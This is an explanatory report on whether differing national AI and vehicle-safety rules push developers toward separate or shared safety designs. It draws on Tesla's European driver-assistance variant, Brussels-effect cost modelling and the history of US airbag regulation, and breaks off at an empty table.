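# Whether different national AI rules lead to different safety designs

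## What a safety architecture is and how national rules can shape it

Governments regulate the same technology differently, so companies that sell in several countries sometimes build different versions of it. For example, a driver in Amsterdam and a driver in Los Angeles can own the same Tesla model but get different driver-assistance software, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved the European version, states that the two versions are not comparable. *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* (Nedelea) reports that the American version has a "Mad Max" mode that in some circumstances drives far above the speed limit. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that in Europe Tesla now caps speeding at 10 per cent over the limit, down from 50, and that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h.

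Countries are writing different rules on who must oversee AI systems and who pays when those systems cause harm. These differences might lead developers to adopt safety designs that cannot coexist in one system, or they might let each country learn from what the others try.

### Safety architecture, divergence and conflict

A system's safety architecture consists of the parts that prevent or limit harm, including any human role, and how they are arranged. In the European Tesla, it includes the speed cap, the sensors that check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take over, the warnings if they are not, and a lockout that temporarily disables the system if the driver keeps ignoring the warnings. It also includes the driver, who, as RDW stresses, remains responsible throughout. Without a driver, the same software would need a different architecture because nobody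 would be there to catch its mistakes.

A divergence is a difference between the rules that two jurisdictions apply to the same kind of product. Often one rule is just stricter than the other. If one country lets a car exceed the speed limit by at most 10 per cent and another sets no cap, a car with a 10 per cent cap is legal in both. Rules conflict when no single design can satisfy both. For example, if two neighbours claim the same province and each requires digital maps to show the province as its own territory, one map cannot comply with both laws. A variant is a version of a product that a company builds or configures for one jurisdiction. A navigation app could switch maps based on the user's location, but it would then contain two variants.

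At least on speed, the European rule behind Tesla's two versions is stricter than the American rules but compatible with them. No American rule requires a car to exceed the European cap, so Tesla could have used that cap everywhere. It chose to maintain two versions instead. Different products in two countries are therefore weak evidence that the countries' rules conflict.

### Five kinds of rule

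How much room an engineer keeps depends on what the rule binds.

A design rule prescribes a part or a feature. China's labelling measures of September 2025, described in the University of Turku's survey of EU, American and Chinese rules, *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, require two labels on AI-generated content, one that people can see or hear and one in the file's data. Engineers decide little beyond how to code the labels. Inspectors can easily check compliance with such a rule, but the rule becomes outdated because better safeguards that nobody had thought of when it was drafted don't count towards compliance. A ban is the most extreme kind of design rule. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* summary, the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Apart from narrow exceptions, better engineering cannot make such a product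 lawful there.

A performance rule sets a required result and a way to measure it. For example, a car must stop within a set distance from a given speed, and the maker may use any brakes that achieve this. Such rules leave makers a lot of freedom but depend on good tests, which are hard to find for language models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares these models with systems that do one job, such as scoring loan applications. Evaluators of a loan-scoring system hold back some data with known outcomes and count how often the system predicts them correctly. A general-purpose model has no single job, so it has no equivalent set of correct answers. Testers instead use benchmarks of broad abilities, whose scores are often only tenuously linked to performance in real use. Regulators who want something measurable turn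 to the size of the model or the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues consider these poor proxies for harm and call the resulting rules broad in scope but shallow. Their criticism has less force where a computing threshold only decides which companies must do further safety work.

A process rule governs how a developer works. Its most demanding form is a duty to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes close to this. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a signatory identifies the large-scale risks of its model, sets tiers of risk and the criteria for accepting them, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe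 the harms are. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. The company must also write down its reasoning and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, but its engineers keep nearly all their freedom over the design. Two developers could therefore satisfy the code with quite different architectures. A persistent weakness of process rules is that a lenient developer could write lenient criteria.

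Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country. It regulates where the servers are, not how the product behaves, but it can still affect the behaviour of a system that learns from data. If hospital scans may not leave a country, a developer abroad cannot pool them with scans from elsewhere, and the model may learn less about that country's patients.

Liability rules require payment after harm occurs. In principle, they give engineers more freedom than any other kind of rule, since a company can choose any design if it can pay for the failures. In practice, the pressure on design depends on who has to pay and what courts accept as reasonable care. Who should pay is in dispute in the United States. According to the University of Turku survey, the White House's policy framework of March 2026 includes a request that Congress stop states from holding developers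 liable when third parties misuse their models. Developers with that protection would have less financial reason to build safeguards against misuse, though their reputation and customers might still give them one.

### Approval before sale and checks afterwards

Rules with the same content can work differently depending on when an authority checks compliance. Under type approval, the authority must approve a product before a company may sell it. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets the rules, and the authority checks afterwards. RDW explains that European countries admit vehicles by type approval and the United States by self-certification.

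Type approval gives the regulator a say in the design while it is still easy to change. RDW examined Tesla's system for more than a year and a half, on a test track and on public roads, before any Dutch customer could use it. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it also analysed data from cars that had driven in Europe, collected its own data and still monitors the system. Later changes also go through RDW. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that the cut in the speed margin took effect only after RDW had approved a set of changes that Tesla requested. Under self-certification, the maker interprets the rules itself and can release a new version at once, but it risks a recall if the authority later disagrees.

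### Where a rule can take hold in a language model

Developers build a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in stages. They first train a base model on an enormous body of text by hiding words and having the model predict them. According to Wang and colleagues, the model builds up an internal representation of words this way, which it can then use for tasks it was not trained on.

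The earliest thing a rule can affect is the choice of training text. A company that signs the EU code must keep its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, away from material that a site uses technical measures to block. Kyrychenko and colleagues read this duty as worldwide, so an American company that trained on a pirate website in Ukraine could not sell the model in the EU. Training data is also the hardest thing to change later. A trained model contains no record of a person that a company could simply delete, as it could from a database, and methods for removing what a model has learned are still a research problem.

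Post-training follows that first, general stage and shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. It modifies a model that already works, and Wang and colleagues note that a company can fine-tune a model this way without knowing how its original developer built it. Adapting a language model to one country therefore takes less work than adapting a task-specific system, which engineers usually rebuild from scratch for a new task.

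The remaining places lie outside what the model has learned. Standing instructions, or the system prompt, are text that the model receives before each conversation and that sets its role and limits. An output filter is a separate program that checks or blocks what the model receives or produces. Access controls determine who may use the model and from where, and logging determines what records remain. The EU code also covers access, requiring signatories to let several independent evaluators examine the model free of charge, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

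A core change alters what a system has learned or is built on, for example through its training data or post-training. An edge change alters the limits, filters or settings around the system. Early forking means splitting a product into variants at a foundational stage, such as base-model training, after which the company has to repeat every later step for each variant.

Developers can often choose which part of an AI system to change to comply with a rule. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The developer of an image generator might remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse such requests, or filter its output. These options are not equally robust, because anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it without the filter but would have to train it further to teach it what was left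 out of the training data.

Outsiders also have difficulty telling core changes from edge changes. Tesla's speed cap looks like an edge change, a number the software checks before accelerating the car. RDW said that the European and American versions do not correspond one to one, but its statement does not specify whether the learned driving model also differs.

### What incompatible approaches to alignment would be

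Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that its developers intend. National rules influence which limits developers choose, and they can require or forbid particular methods of training and checking a model.

Two approaches to alignment are strictly incompatible if no single trained model could satisfy both, whatever instructions, filters and access controls a company added. Most differences between countries don't require separate models. For example, the same model can discuss an election in one country and decline to in another if the company gives it different instructions for each.

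Some national rules could be impossible to satisfy with a single model. Suppose Country A forbids developers to train a model's chain of thought, so that inspectors can read it as an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, while Country B requires developers to train the chain of thought until banned subjects no longer appear in it. No filter could reconcile these laws, because they govern how the model is trained. The company would need two models from post-training onwards. The example suggests that incompatibilities are more likely to come from rules about how developers may train a model than from rules about what the model may say. There are also likely to be intermediate cases, in which one model could satisfy both countries but would do worse at each task than a model made for one of them. Engineers will disagree about how to classify those cases.

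### AI law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. Its first eight bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most other provisions, and enforcement, began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of spring 2026, and states have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to mitigate risk. A presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. China regulates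 AI through many narrow measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative services and labelling. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law brought AI into national statute for the first time on 1 January 2026. South Korea has a general statute, the Basic Act on AI. For Japan, Kyrychenko and colleagues list principles and guidelines for business.

Because the EU postponed its high-risk rules, their effect on design is still hard to assess. The European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that spell out what the rules require. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Until the others follow, engineers are designing without detailed requirements. The three largest jurisdictions share some aims. According to the University of Turku survey, the EU, China and various American state proposals all provide for disclosure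 of AI-generated content, although the scope and method differ.

### Four responses to a rule

A company that faces a new rule can respond in four ways.

| Response | In a car | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The brakes already meet the required distance | The chatbot already tells users that it is an AI |
| Edge change | A lower cap on speed | A new filter or new standing instructions |
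| Core change | A driving model retrained on local roads | A base model retrained without certain data |
| Withdrawal from the market | The feature stays off in that country | The company blocks users there |

"No change" also covers a company that ignores a rule because it expects no enforcement. A late launch is best treated as a temporary withdrawal, since drivers or users go without the product in the meantime. Companies can combine the responses over time, for example by leaving a market and returning a year later with an edge change. A company that retrains its model to satisfy one country can sell the new model only there or switch every customer to it, so the response alone does not determine how many versions exist.

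## When a company builds one design for the world and when it builds several

A company that redesigns a product for one strict market can sell the new version only there or sell it everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled this choice to predict how far the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, would change products outside Europe. They were looking for a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules for products they sell elsewhere, although no law there requires it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the theory, and the usual example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis, which found that 58 per cent of popular websites offered American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to move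 it to another service.

### Whether to stay, then whether to split

A company first decides whether to stay in a market with strict rules, and it stays if its sales there would still be profitable after the cost of complying. This is more likely in a large market, and Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15 per cent of the world market for AI. If the company stays, it can spread those rules abroad only if it also sells in other regions. EU rules on chemicals spread widely because chemical makers trade worldwide, but EU rules on metals did not, since most metal producers serve one region.

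If the company stays, it has to decide whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. By then it has already paid to design that version, so the design cost no longer affects the choice. One design for the world is more profitable than two versions when

*D* > *L* + (*c* × *Q*)

Here *D* is the duplication cost, the extra cost of building, testing and maintaining a second version. *L* is the revenue the company would lose elsewhere because some customers there dislike the compliant version. *c* is the extra cost of serving one user with the compliant version, and *Q* is the number of users elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung's inequality has more terms. For example, they list separately the costs of making the second version meet other countries' rules and of working out which customers should get which version, both of which are included in *D* here.

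*L* can be negative. If customers outside the EU see EU compliance as a sign of quality, the compliant version earns more than the alternative. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU safety rules, works this way in Australia and New Zealand.

The size of *c* depends mainly on whether people have to do the work. Software that logs a model's decisions costs little more for a million extra users, but human oversight requires more staff. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Facebook, which had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators according to a 2021 report. They expect the number of moderators to grow almost in proportion to the number of users.

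### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot company has 100 million users outside the EU, and the EU introduces a rule. Giving those users the compliant version would cost an extra $0.40 per user and lose $20 million in revenue overall. These numbers are invented and cover the lifetime of one model. Using the compliant version everywhere would therefore cost the company $20 million + ($0.40 × 100 million) = $60 million. If a second version costs less than that, the company should build separate versions.

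| How the company meets the EU rule | Duplication cost | Threshold | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter for EU users | $3 million | $60 million | Variants |
| Separate base model for the EU | $500 million | $60 million | One design |
| Separate base model, and *c* rises to $5 | $500 million | $520 million | Variants |

In the last row, the rule also requires people to review some of the chatbot's answers, which raises the extra cost per user from $0.40 to $5. The company's choice changes at $4.80, where the threshold reaches $500 million. With the filter, the company builds variants even if *c* is zero, because the $20 million in lost revenue alone exceeds the filter's cost.

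The example also shows that the two decisions depend on each other. In the second row, the cheapest way to serve both markets is to sell the EU version everywhere and accept a loss of $60 million elsewhere. That loss is part of the cost of staying in the EU, so the company should leave if it expects to earn less than $60 million there after paying to comply.

### Early forking

Early forking makes *D* large because the company has to repeat every later step. The company also loses economies of scale, since two base models need two training runs and each learns from only part of the company's users. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, cost about $4.6 million to train, and note that the computing power behind leading models had been doubling roughly every six months. Late forks can be very cheap. When European rules on driver assistance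 changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Whether a company builds one design or several depends more on which stage of development a rule affects than on how strict the rule is. If one country banned chatbots from discussing politics at all, a company could comply by adding a filter there, and users abroad wouldn't notice. A milder rule might require only that developers remove a small category of documents from the training data, but complying in just one country would take a separate base model, so the company would probably remove the documents for everyone.

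Making a rule stricter can stop it from spreading. The EU's rule has to be stricter than other countries' rules in some respect, or companies would have no stricter design to use abroad. Beyond that, a stricter rule tends to make the product less attractive or more expensive to run, which raises *L* and *c* and favours variants. The exception is a rule so strict that companies can't satisfy it with edge changes. For example, if a regulator required that a model be unable to give instructions for making a weapon even after someone had removed its filters, the developer would have to change the model itself.

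It is unclear how many rules require companies to split their designs early in development. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this would depend on how far developers can shape a model's behaviour through fine-tuning and filtering. The more these techniques can do, the fewer rules on behaviour will spread beyond the jurisdictions that set them.

Companies that already maintain separate versions have less reason to merge them, since they have paid much of the duplication cost. The draft AI Act's requirements on training data could therefore encourage either one design or several. They apply early in development, which favours one design. But the draft also said that data for high-risk systems should reflect the place where people will use the system. If regulators took this to mean that developers must train on European data, companies would need a European version anyway and could leave their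 other versions unchanged.

### What forecasters expected of the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the Commission's draft.

| Part of the draft AI Act | Expected to spread? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Likely, if the requirements are new | Makers sell one product worldwide, and a second version could mean repeating safety studies |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | A second version might need separate training |
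| Hiring and managing workers | Plausible | International platforms are hard to split, but the rules might make the systems perform worse |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | Modest chance | Companies can easily show the notice only in the EU |
| Credit scoring and government uses | Unlikely | Most suppliers serve one region |
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Companies can simply not offer them in the EU |

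They also expected that requirements on documentation, risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity would spread more easily than others, because most of their cost comes at the start. They reached no conclusion on liability, since researchers had struggled to show that liability rules lead companies to change their products at all.

*The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a Brookings analysis by Alex Engler from the same year, predicted a more limited effect. Engler agreed that the rules would spread for physical products, because a second production line is expensive. He expected the same for large online platforms. LinkedIn's job recommendations, for example, draw on a single worldwide network of users, so LinkedIn would find it hard to separate out a European model. But a company that makes software for screening job applicants may already build different models for different jobs and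 regions, so keeping its European models separate would add almost no cost. Engler thought such a company would follow the EU rules only for those models, especially where compliance takes work on every model, as data cleaning and human oversight do.

One reply to Engler is that these local products are increasingly built on the same underlying technology. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, point out that most AI providers build on components or trained models from a few large companies. A small provider cannot make a European version of a base model it doesn't control, and if the large company has adapted its model to EU rules, every product built on it is affected. This reply holds for rules on how companies train base models, but not for rules that a small provider can satisfy with its own fine-tuning or filter.

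The two forecasts also differed on notices that tell users they are talking to a chatbot. Engler expected most websites to show them worldwide because adding one is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure because showing them only to Europeans is also trivial. Since either option costs a company almost nothing, the result depends on whether customers outside Europe like the notice.

### What has happened since

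Nobody can yet test the forecasts for medical devices and hiring software, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) judged it too early to measure the AI Act's effect abroad. The duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI has applied only since August 2026. Late that month, *Europe's AI Act gets real* (Axios, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct under the Act.

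The largest body of evidence so far comes from what companies publish about themselves. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed 2,973 companies worldwide, and only 13 per cent had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 per cent, or about 200 companies, cited the EU AI Act. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47 per cent of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU, which the foundation described as a Brussels effect. That is just under 100 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample. Some of them also sell in the EU and have to comply there anyway, and a company can cite a law without changing its products.

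Some of the foundation's other findings fit the model better. Non-EU companies that cite the Act did even better than EU companies on AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. A company pays for these mostly once and can then apply them everywhere. Only 12.4 per cent of all companies required a person to review individual AI decisions, which costs more as users are added. This is weak support for the model, since companies might neglect human review for many other reasons.

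Other observers see less influence than the EU had with earlier laws. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion piece, is more optimistic about the AI Act, but says that some American companies, which it doesn't name, responded to earlier EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the think tank CEPA, reports that few governments have copied the Act. That is a separate matter from what companies sell. CEPA adds that a few technology giants could still spread the EU's requirements to their suppliers if they found it cheaper to build a single version.

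### Whether spreading the AI Act would be good

Almada and Radu expect parts of the AI Act to spread beyond the EU and worry about the consequences. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and modeled it on product safety law. Such laws treat risk as a harm's probability multiplied by its severity. This works for a machine that might crush a hand, but works badly for harms that are hard to quantify or practices that do little damage each time but a lot over time. The Act's requirements are also abstract, so engineers have to decide what they mean in software, and a misreading may persist because large systems are slow to change. If companies sell one design everywhere, the misreading reaches other countries too. People outside the EU may then assume that a compliant product protects their rights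 when it doesn't.

Almada and Radu accept that most countries are free to pass stronger laws of their own, but they point out that many lack the technical expertise and may copy the EU instead. Even a narrow set of safeguards is an improvement if, without the Act, a company would have sold a product with none. The side effect does harm only where the Act displaces something better, for example because a company stops checking for harms that the EU doesn't require it to check for. Almada and Radu give reasons to expect this but don't measure how often it happens.

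### When no single design is lawful everywhere

Siegmann and Anderljung assume in their model that any product complying with EU rules is lawful everywhere else. They call this a simplification and note that incompatible rules elsewhere would undermine the Brussels effect. If another country forbids what the EU requires, the company cannot sell one design in both places and must either maintain two or withdraw from one market. A second design is worthwhile if the company's profit in the less profitable market exceeds its added cost.

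Suppose the invented chatbot company would earn $200 million in the EU and more than that elsewhere. If the laws conflict but a $3 million filter is enough to adapt the chatbot to each market, the company builds separate versions and stays in both markets. If the laws conflict over how to train the base model, the company would need a second model costing $500 million, so it leaves the EU. If the EU's rule were stricter than the others but compatible with them, the company would avoid the $500 million cost by selling the EU version everywhere. When duplication is expensive, companies therefore use one safety design everywhere if the rules are compatible, but leave markets if the rules conflict.

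Siegmann and Anderljung mention that Google and Facebook applied an EU code of conduct on hate speech worldwide. In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, warned technology companies against this kind of uniform policy. Reuters' *FTC Chair warns tech firms not to weaken data privacy* (2025) names Apple and Alphabet among them. Ferguson's letter argues that a company may break federal law on unfair or deceptive practices if it censors Americans or weakens their encryption to satisfy a foreign government. This argument has not been tested in court. If courts accepted it, companies could no longer apply some European moderation policies worldwide, but they could still apply them in Europe.

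In July 2026 the FTC made a similar argument about AI models, this time against American states. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output to comply with a state law, and gives Colorado's AI Act as an example. The FTC considers such a law invalid to the extent that it conflicts with federal rules. But the statement also says that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about what its model is designed to do. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that it knew of no state AI law that prevents a company from also complying with federal law. If that is right, a clear notice to users could resolve the alleged conflict, and one model could serve every state.

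### Regulatory arbitrage

Companies can also respond to strict rules by moving the regulated work to a place with laxer ones, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move development elsewhere, and that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. The article gives no example of an AI developer that has moved for this reason.

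Whether a company can avoid a rule by moving depends on what the rule covers. The AI Act covers systems whose output people use in the EU, wherever the developer works. Almada and Radu conclude that a provider cannot escape the Act by moving abroad unless it also gives up its European customers. A rule that applies to research done inside a country is much easier to avoid, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected research to leave the EU if the Act covered it. They thought business customers with factories in Europe would rarely move them, because moving is expensive, but might build new ones elsewhere. Developers might also launch products in other markets first.

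Under the AI Act, a provider can sometimes avoid the rules for high-risk systems without moving to another jurisdiction, by declaring that its system doesn't pose a high risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that these providers no longer have to register their systems in an EU database. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, lawmakers rejected the proposal, so authorities can still see which providers have used the exemption.

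Rules that apply only when a company sells a product don't cover harms that occur earlier, such as the theft of a powerful model before its release. A government could try to cover these harms by regulating how foreign developers train any model they later sell in its market. But if several governments did this, one training run would have to satisfy all their rules, which might conflict. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes this general problem as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, and expects it to push countries with similar interests to form clubs with harmonised rules.

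## Airbags and crash protection in the United States and Europe

Standard 208, the American rule on protecting people in frontal crashes, is a performance rule. Until 1997, a car had to hit a rigid barrier at 30 mph (48 km/h) with dummies the size of an average man in both front seats, and the forces on the dummies had to stay below set limits. The car had to pass both with belted dummies and with unbelted ones. Australia's rule had the same technical requirements, except that the dummies always wore belts.

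The two rules suited drivers with different belt habits. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, puts American belt use in the early 1980s at less than 15 per cent. Australian states began to make belts compulsory in 1970, and by the late 1990s more than 95 per cent of people in front seats wore them. American regulators did not rely on people to fasten their belts, so the airbag had to provide more of the protection.

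### Why an unbelted dummy needs a forceful airbag

In a 30 mph barrier crash, the front of the car crumples at once, but the people inside stay in their seats for about the first 50 milliseconds. Over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds the cabin comes to a stop, while an unbelted person keeps moving at almost 30 mph towards the steering wheel or dashboard. The airbag therefore has to fill within the first 50 milliseconds. It then absorbs the person's energy as the body squeezes gas out through vents. A belt would absorb much of that energy, so without one the bag needs more gas at a higher pressure. Kahane explains that this makes the bag most dangerous as it bursts out of its cover, when anyone within about 2 or 3 inches (5 to 8 cm) of the cover is at risk.

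The unbelted test also influenced when airbags fire. An unbelted person in an abrupt crash needs the bag early, so the sensor has to decide early whether to fire it. Frampton, Welsh and colleagues, in *The Effect of Frontal Airbags on Belted Driver Injury Patterns*, point out that this timing determines how severe a crash must be for the bag to fire.

Standard 208's crash test encouraged forceful airbags but left engineers some choice. The standard didn't specify how strong an airbag should be, and makers could also change its position, its folds or the straps that limit how far it extends. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), a rule from the American road safety regulator, notes that some makers had already weakened some of their airbags before the test changed in 1997.

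### How far the designs differed

European makers designed airbags mainly for people wearing seat belts. According to Frampton and colleagues, European airbags were generally less powerful than American ones and fired only in more severe crashes. Their crash records from Germany and the United States support the claim about severity. In crashes that changed a car's speed by up to 10 km/h, 4 per cent of airbags fired in the German sample and 49 per cent in the American one. Between 11 and 30 km/h, 45 to 60 per cent fired in Germany and 78 to 96 per cent in the United States. Above 30 km/h, most airbags fired in both countries.

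This comparison is rough because the American sample contained only cars that had to be towed, whereas the German researchers selected crashes by injury. Some of the European cars also had American airbag systems, which would make the difference look smaller. Firing airbags in crashes below 30 km/h had little effect on injuries to belted drivers in Germany.

In *Assessment of Advanced Air Bag Technology and Less Aggressive Air Bag Designs*, Rains, Prasad and colleagues from NHTSA and Australia's Federal Office of Road Safety put a Holden Commodore, one of Australia's two best-selling cars, through the American unbelted test. The car passed, even though Holden had designed its airbags for belted people and left out knee bolsters, the padded panels that stop an unbelted person's legs from sliding forward.

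| Measure | American limit | Driver dummy | Passenger dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head injury score | 1,000 | 609 | 571 |
| Chest acceleration | 60 g | 53.8 g | 46.6 g |
| Chest compression | 76.2 mm | 72.5 mm | 13.2 mm |
| Force on the thigh bone | 10 kN | 8.97 kN | 7.76 kN |

The car passed only narrowly on the driver's side. Carmakers usually want results no higher than 80 per cent of a limit, but the driver's chest compression reached 95 per cent. An American maker would probably have wanted a stronger airbag or knee bolsters before selling this car. But the two rules did not conflict, since one design could meet both.

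Rains and colleagues then tested what the airbags would do to people sitting too close. The driver's airbag was gentle enough that a dummy the size of a small woman stayed well below the injury limits, even with its chin or chest against the steering wheel. The passenger airbag was about as aggressive as the full-powered American ones. With a three-year-old dummy against the dashboard, the neck injury score reached 5.55, and the limit is 1. The Australian rule had allowed Holden to fit a gentle passenger airbag but had not required one, because its tests used no child dummies.

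### The deaths and the weaker airbags

NHTSA investigated crashes between 1989 and 2003 in which airbags killed 184 child passengers, 93 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Most of the children were unbelted or wore their belts incorrectly, and many slid towards the dashboard when the driver braked before the crash. Others were infants in rear-facing seats, which hold a baby's head close to the airbag. About three quarters of the drivers were women, many of whom sat close to the wheel.

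These deaths were a small share of adult deaths but a large share of children's. Kahane counted 351 children under 13 who died in frontal crashes between 1990 and 2003 while sitting behind an airbag of the original type. The airbag killed 146 of them, or 42 per cent, in crashes they would otherwise have survived. Among drivers, it caused 78 of 29,361 deaths. Kahane estimates that airbags saved 16,905 drivers and passengers aged 13 or over by the end of 2004. The test used an average-sized male dummy, which represented the people airbags helped, but had no dummy for those they harmed.

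Regulators still had a good reason to test with unbelted dummies. NHTSA estimated that 72 per cent of the people airbags had saved by March 2000 were not wearing a belt, so regulators had to find out whether a weaker airbag would still save unbelted people.

In March 1997, NHTSA let carmakers replace the unbelted barrier crash with a sled test. The sled also simulated a 30 mph crash, but it slowed the dummies over 125 milliseconds, much more gradually than a barrier does. Carmakers had doubted that weaker airbags would readily pass the barrier test. By the start of the 1999 model year, about 99 per cent of models had switched to the sled test. Peak pressure fell by an average of 13 per cent, and pressure rose 24 per cent more slowly in drivers' airbags and 18 per cent more slowly in passengers'. Carmakers could weaken the airbags quickly because they mostly needed to remove some propellant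 or stored gas from the inflator. In the terms used for AI systems, this redesign was closer to an edge change than a core change.

Before allowing the sled test, NHTSA estimated that weaker airbags might increase deaths among unbelted adults by between almost zero and 16 per cent. Kahane's evaluation compared cars certified with the sled test to cars from the model years just before.

| Front-seat occupants | Change in risk of death in frontal crashes | Confidence bounds |
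|---|---|---|
| Children up to 12 | 45% lower | 30% to 56% lower (90% bounds) |
| Drivers | No change | 5% lower to 4% higher (95% bounds) |
| Passengers aged 13 and over | 5% lower, not significant | 13% lower to 5% higher (95% bounds) |

The reduction for children is large and hard to explain by chance. It may understate the benefit of weaker airbags, since some cars certified with the sled test kept their old airbags. The results for adults are less conclusive than "no significant change" suggests. Unbelted drivers had a 5 per cent higher risk of death with the new airbags. This increase was not statistically significant, but even a small real increase would matter because so many drivers die in frontal crashes. The data do rule out a large loss of protection for drivers as a whole.

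The sled test also reduced the difference between American and European airbags. Frampton and colleagues observe that it let American makers use less powerful airbags, although American cars still had to protect unbelted people.

### The advanced-airbag rule of 2000

A weaker airbag can still kill a child who is touching its cover. In May 2000, NHTSA issued a rule that required airbags to respond to whoever was in the seat, and added test dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old. For each child, a maker could design the passenger airbag either to switch off automatically or to inflate gently enough to pass a test with the child dummy close to it. The test for the driver's airbag placed the small female dummy against the steering wheel.

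The option to switch the airbag off mattered because gentle inflation was hard to achieve. Rains and colleagues had tested an airbag that could inflate at several strengths. Even at the weakest setting, the neck injury score for a dummy representing a three-year-old exceeded the limit when the dummy was against the dashboard. The score fell below the limit only when the dummy was about 15 cm away.

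The rule also brought back the barrier crash test for unbelted dummies, and the main dispute was over the test's speed. Several safety and consumer groups wanted 30 mph, as before 1997. Carmakers and airbag suppliers wanted 25 mph, as did the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents. Carmakers feared that the higher speed would force them to make airbags more powerful again. NHTSA provisionally chose 25 mph because it was uncertain whether carmakers could both improve protection in severe crashes and reduce the danger to children. It also set a minimum speed of 20 mph for the unbelted test, partly to avoid pushing carmakers to let airbags fire in milder crashes. The maximum speed for belted dummies was 30 mph, later raised to 35 mph for the dummy representing an average-sized man.

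Carmakers had to phase in advanced airbags between September 2003 and September 2006. These airbags weakened the trade-off behind the original dispute. An airbag with one fixed strength has to suit everyone who might sit in front of it, whereas one with sensors can inflate strongly for an unbelted man and stay off for a child. The sensors make a car more complex, but they also allow the same version to serve countries with different seat-belt habits.

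### Comparing American and European cars as a whole

Crash rules affect many parts of a car besides airbags. In *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*, Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018) asked whether cars built to one region's rules would protect people equally well on the other's roads. Because crashes differ between the regions, comparing injury rates would not answer this, so they used statistics to separate the effect of the cars from the effect of the crashes.

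The American data came from a national sample of crashes that investigators examined in depth. The European data came from similar studies in Britain, France and Germany, plus a smaller set from several EU countries. Flannagan and colleagues weighted the European cases to resemble crashes in the whole EU. They included only cars from model year 2003 or later and front-seat occupants aged 13 or over, in crashes that injured at least one person and left a car needing a tow.

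The researchers used each region's data to build a model that predicts an occupant's risk of serious injury or death. For front and side crashes, the models account for how abruptly the car changed speed, the direction of the impact, the occupant's age and belt use, how far the car's body was pushed in, and other factors. Rollovers had separate models. The researchers then applied both regions' models to the American and European crashes, so each crash had one prediction for a car built to American rules and one for a car built to EU rules.

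| Crashes | Risk in US cars | Risk in EU cars | EU minus US | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
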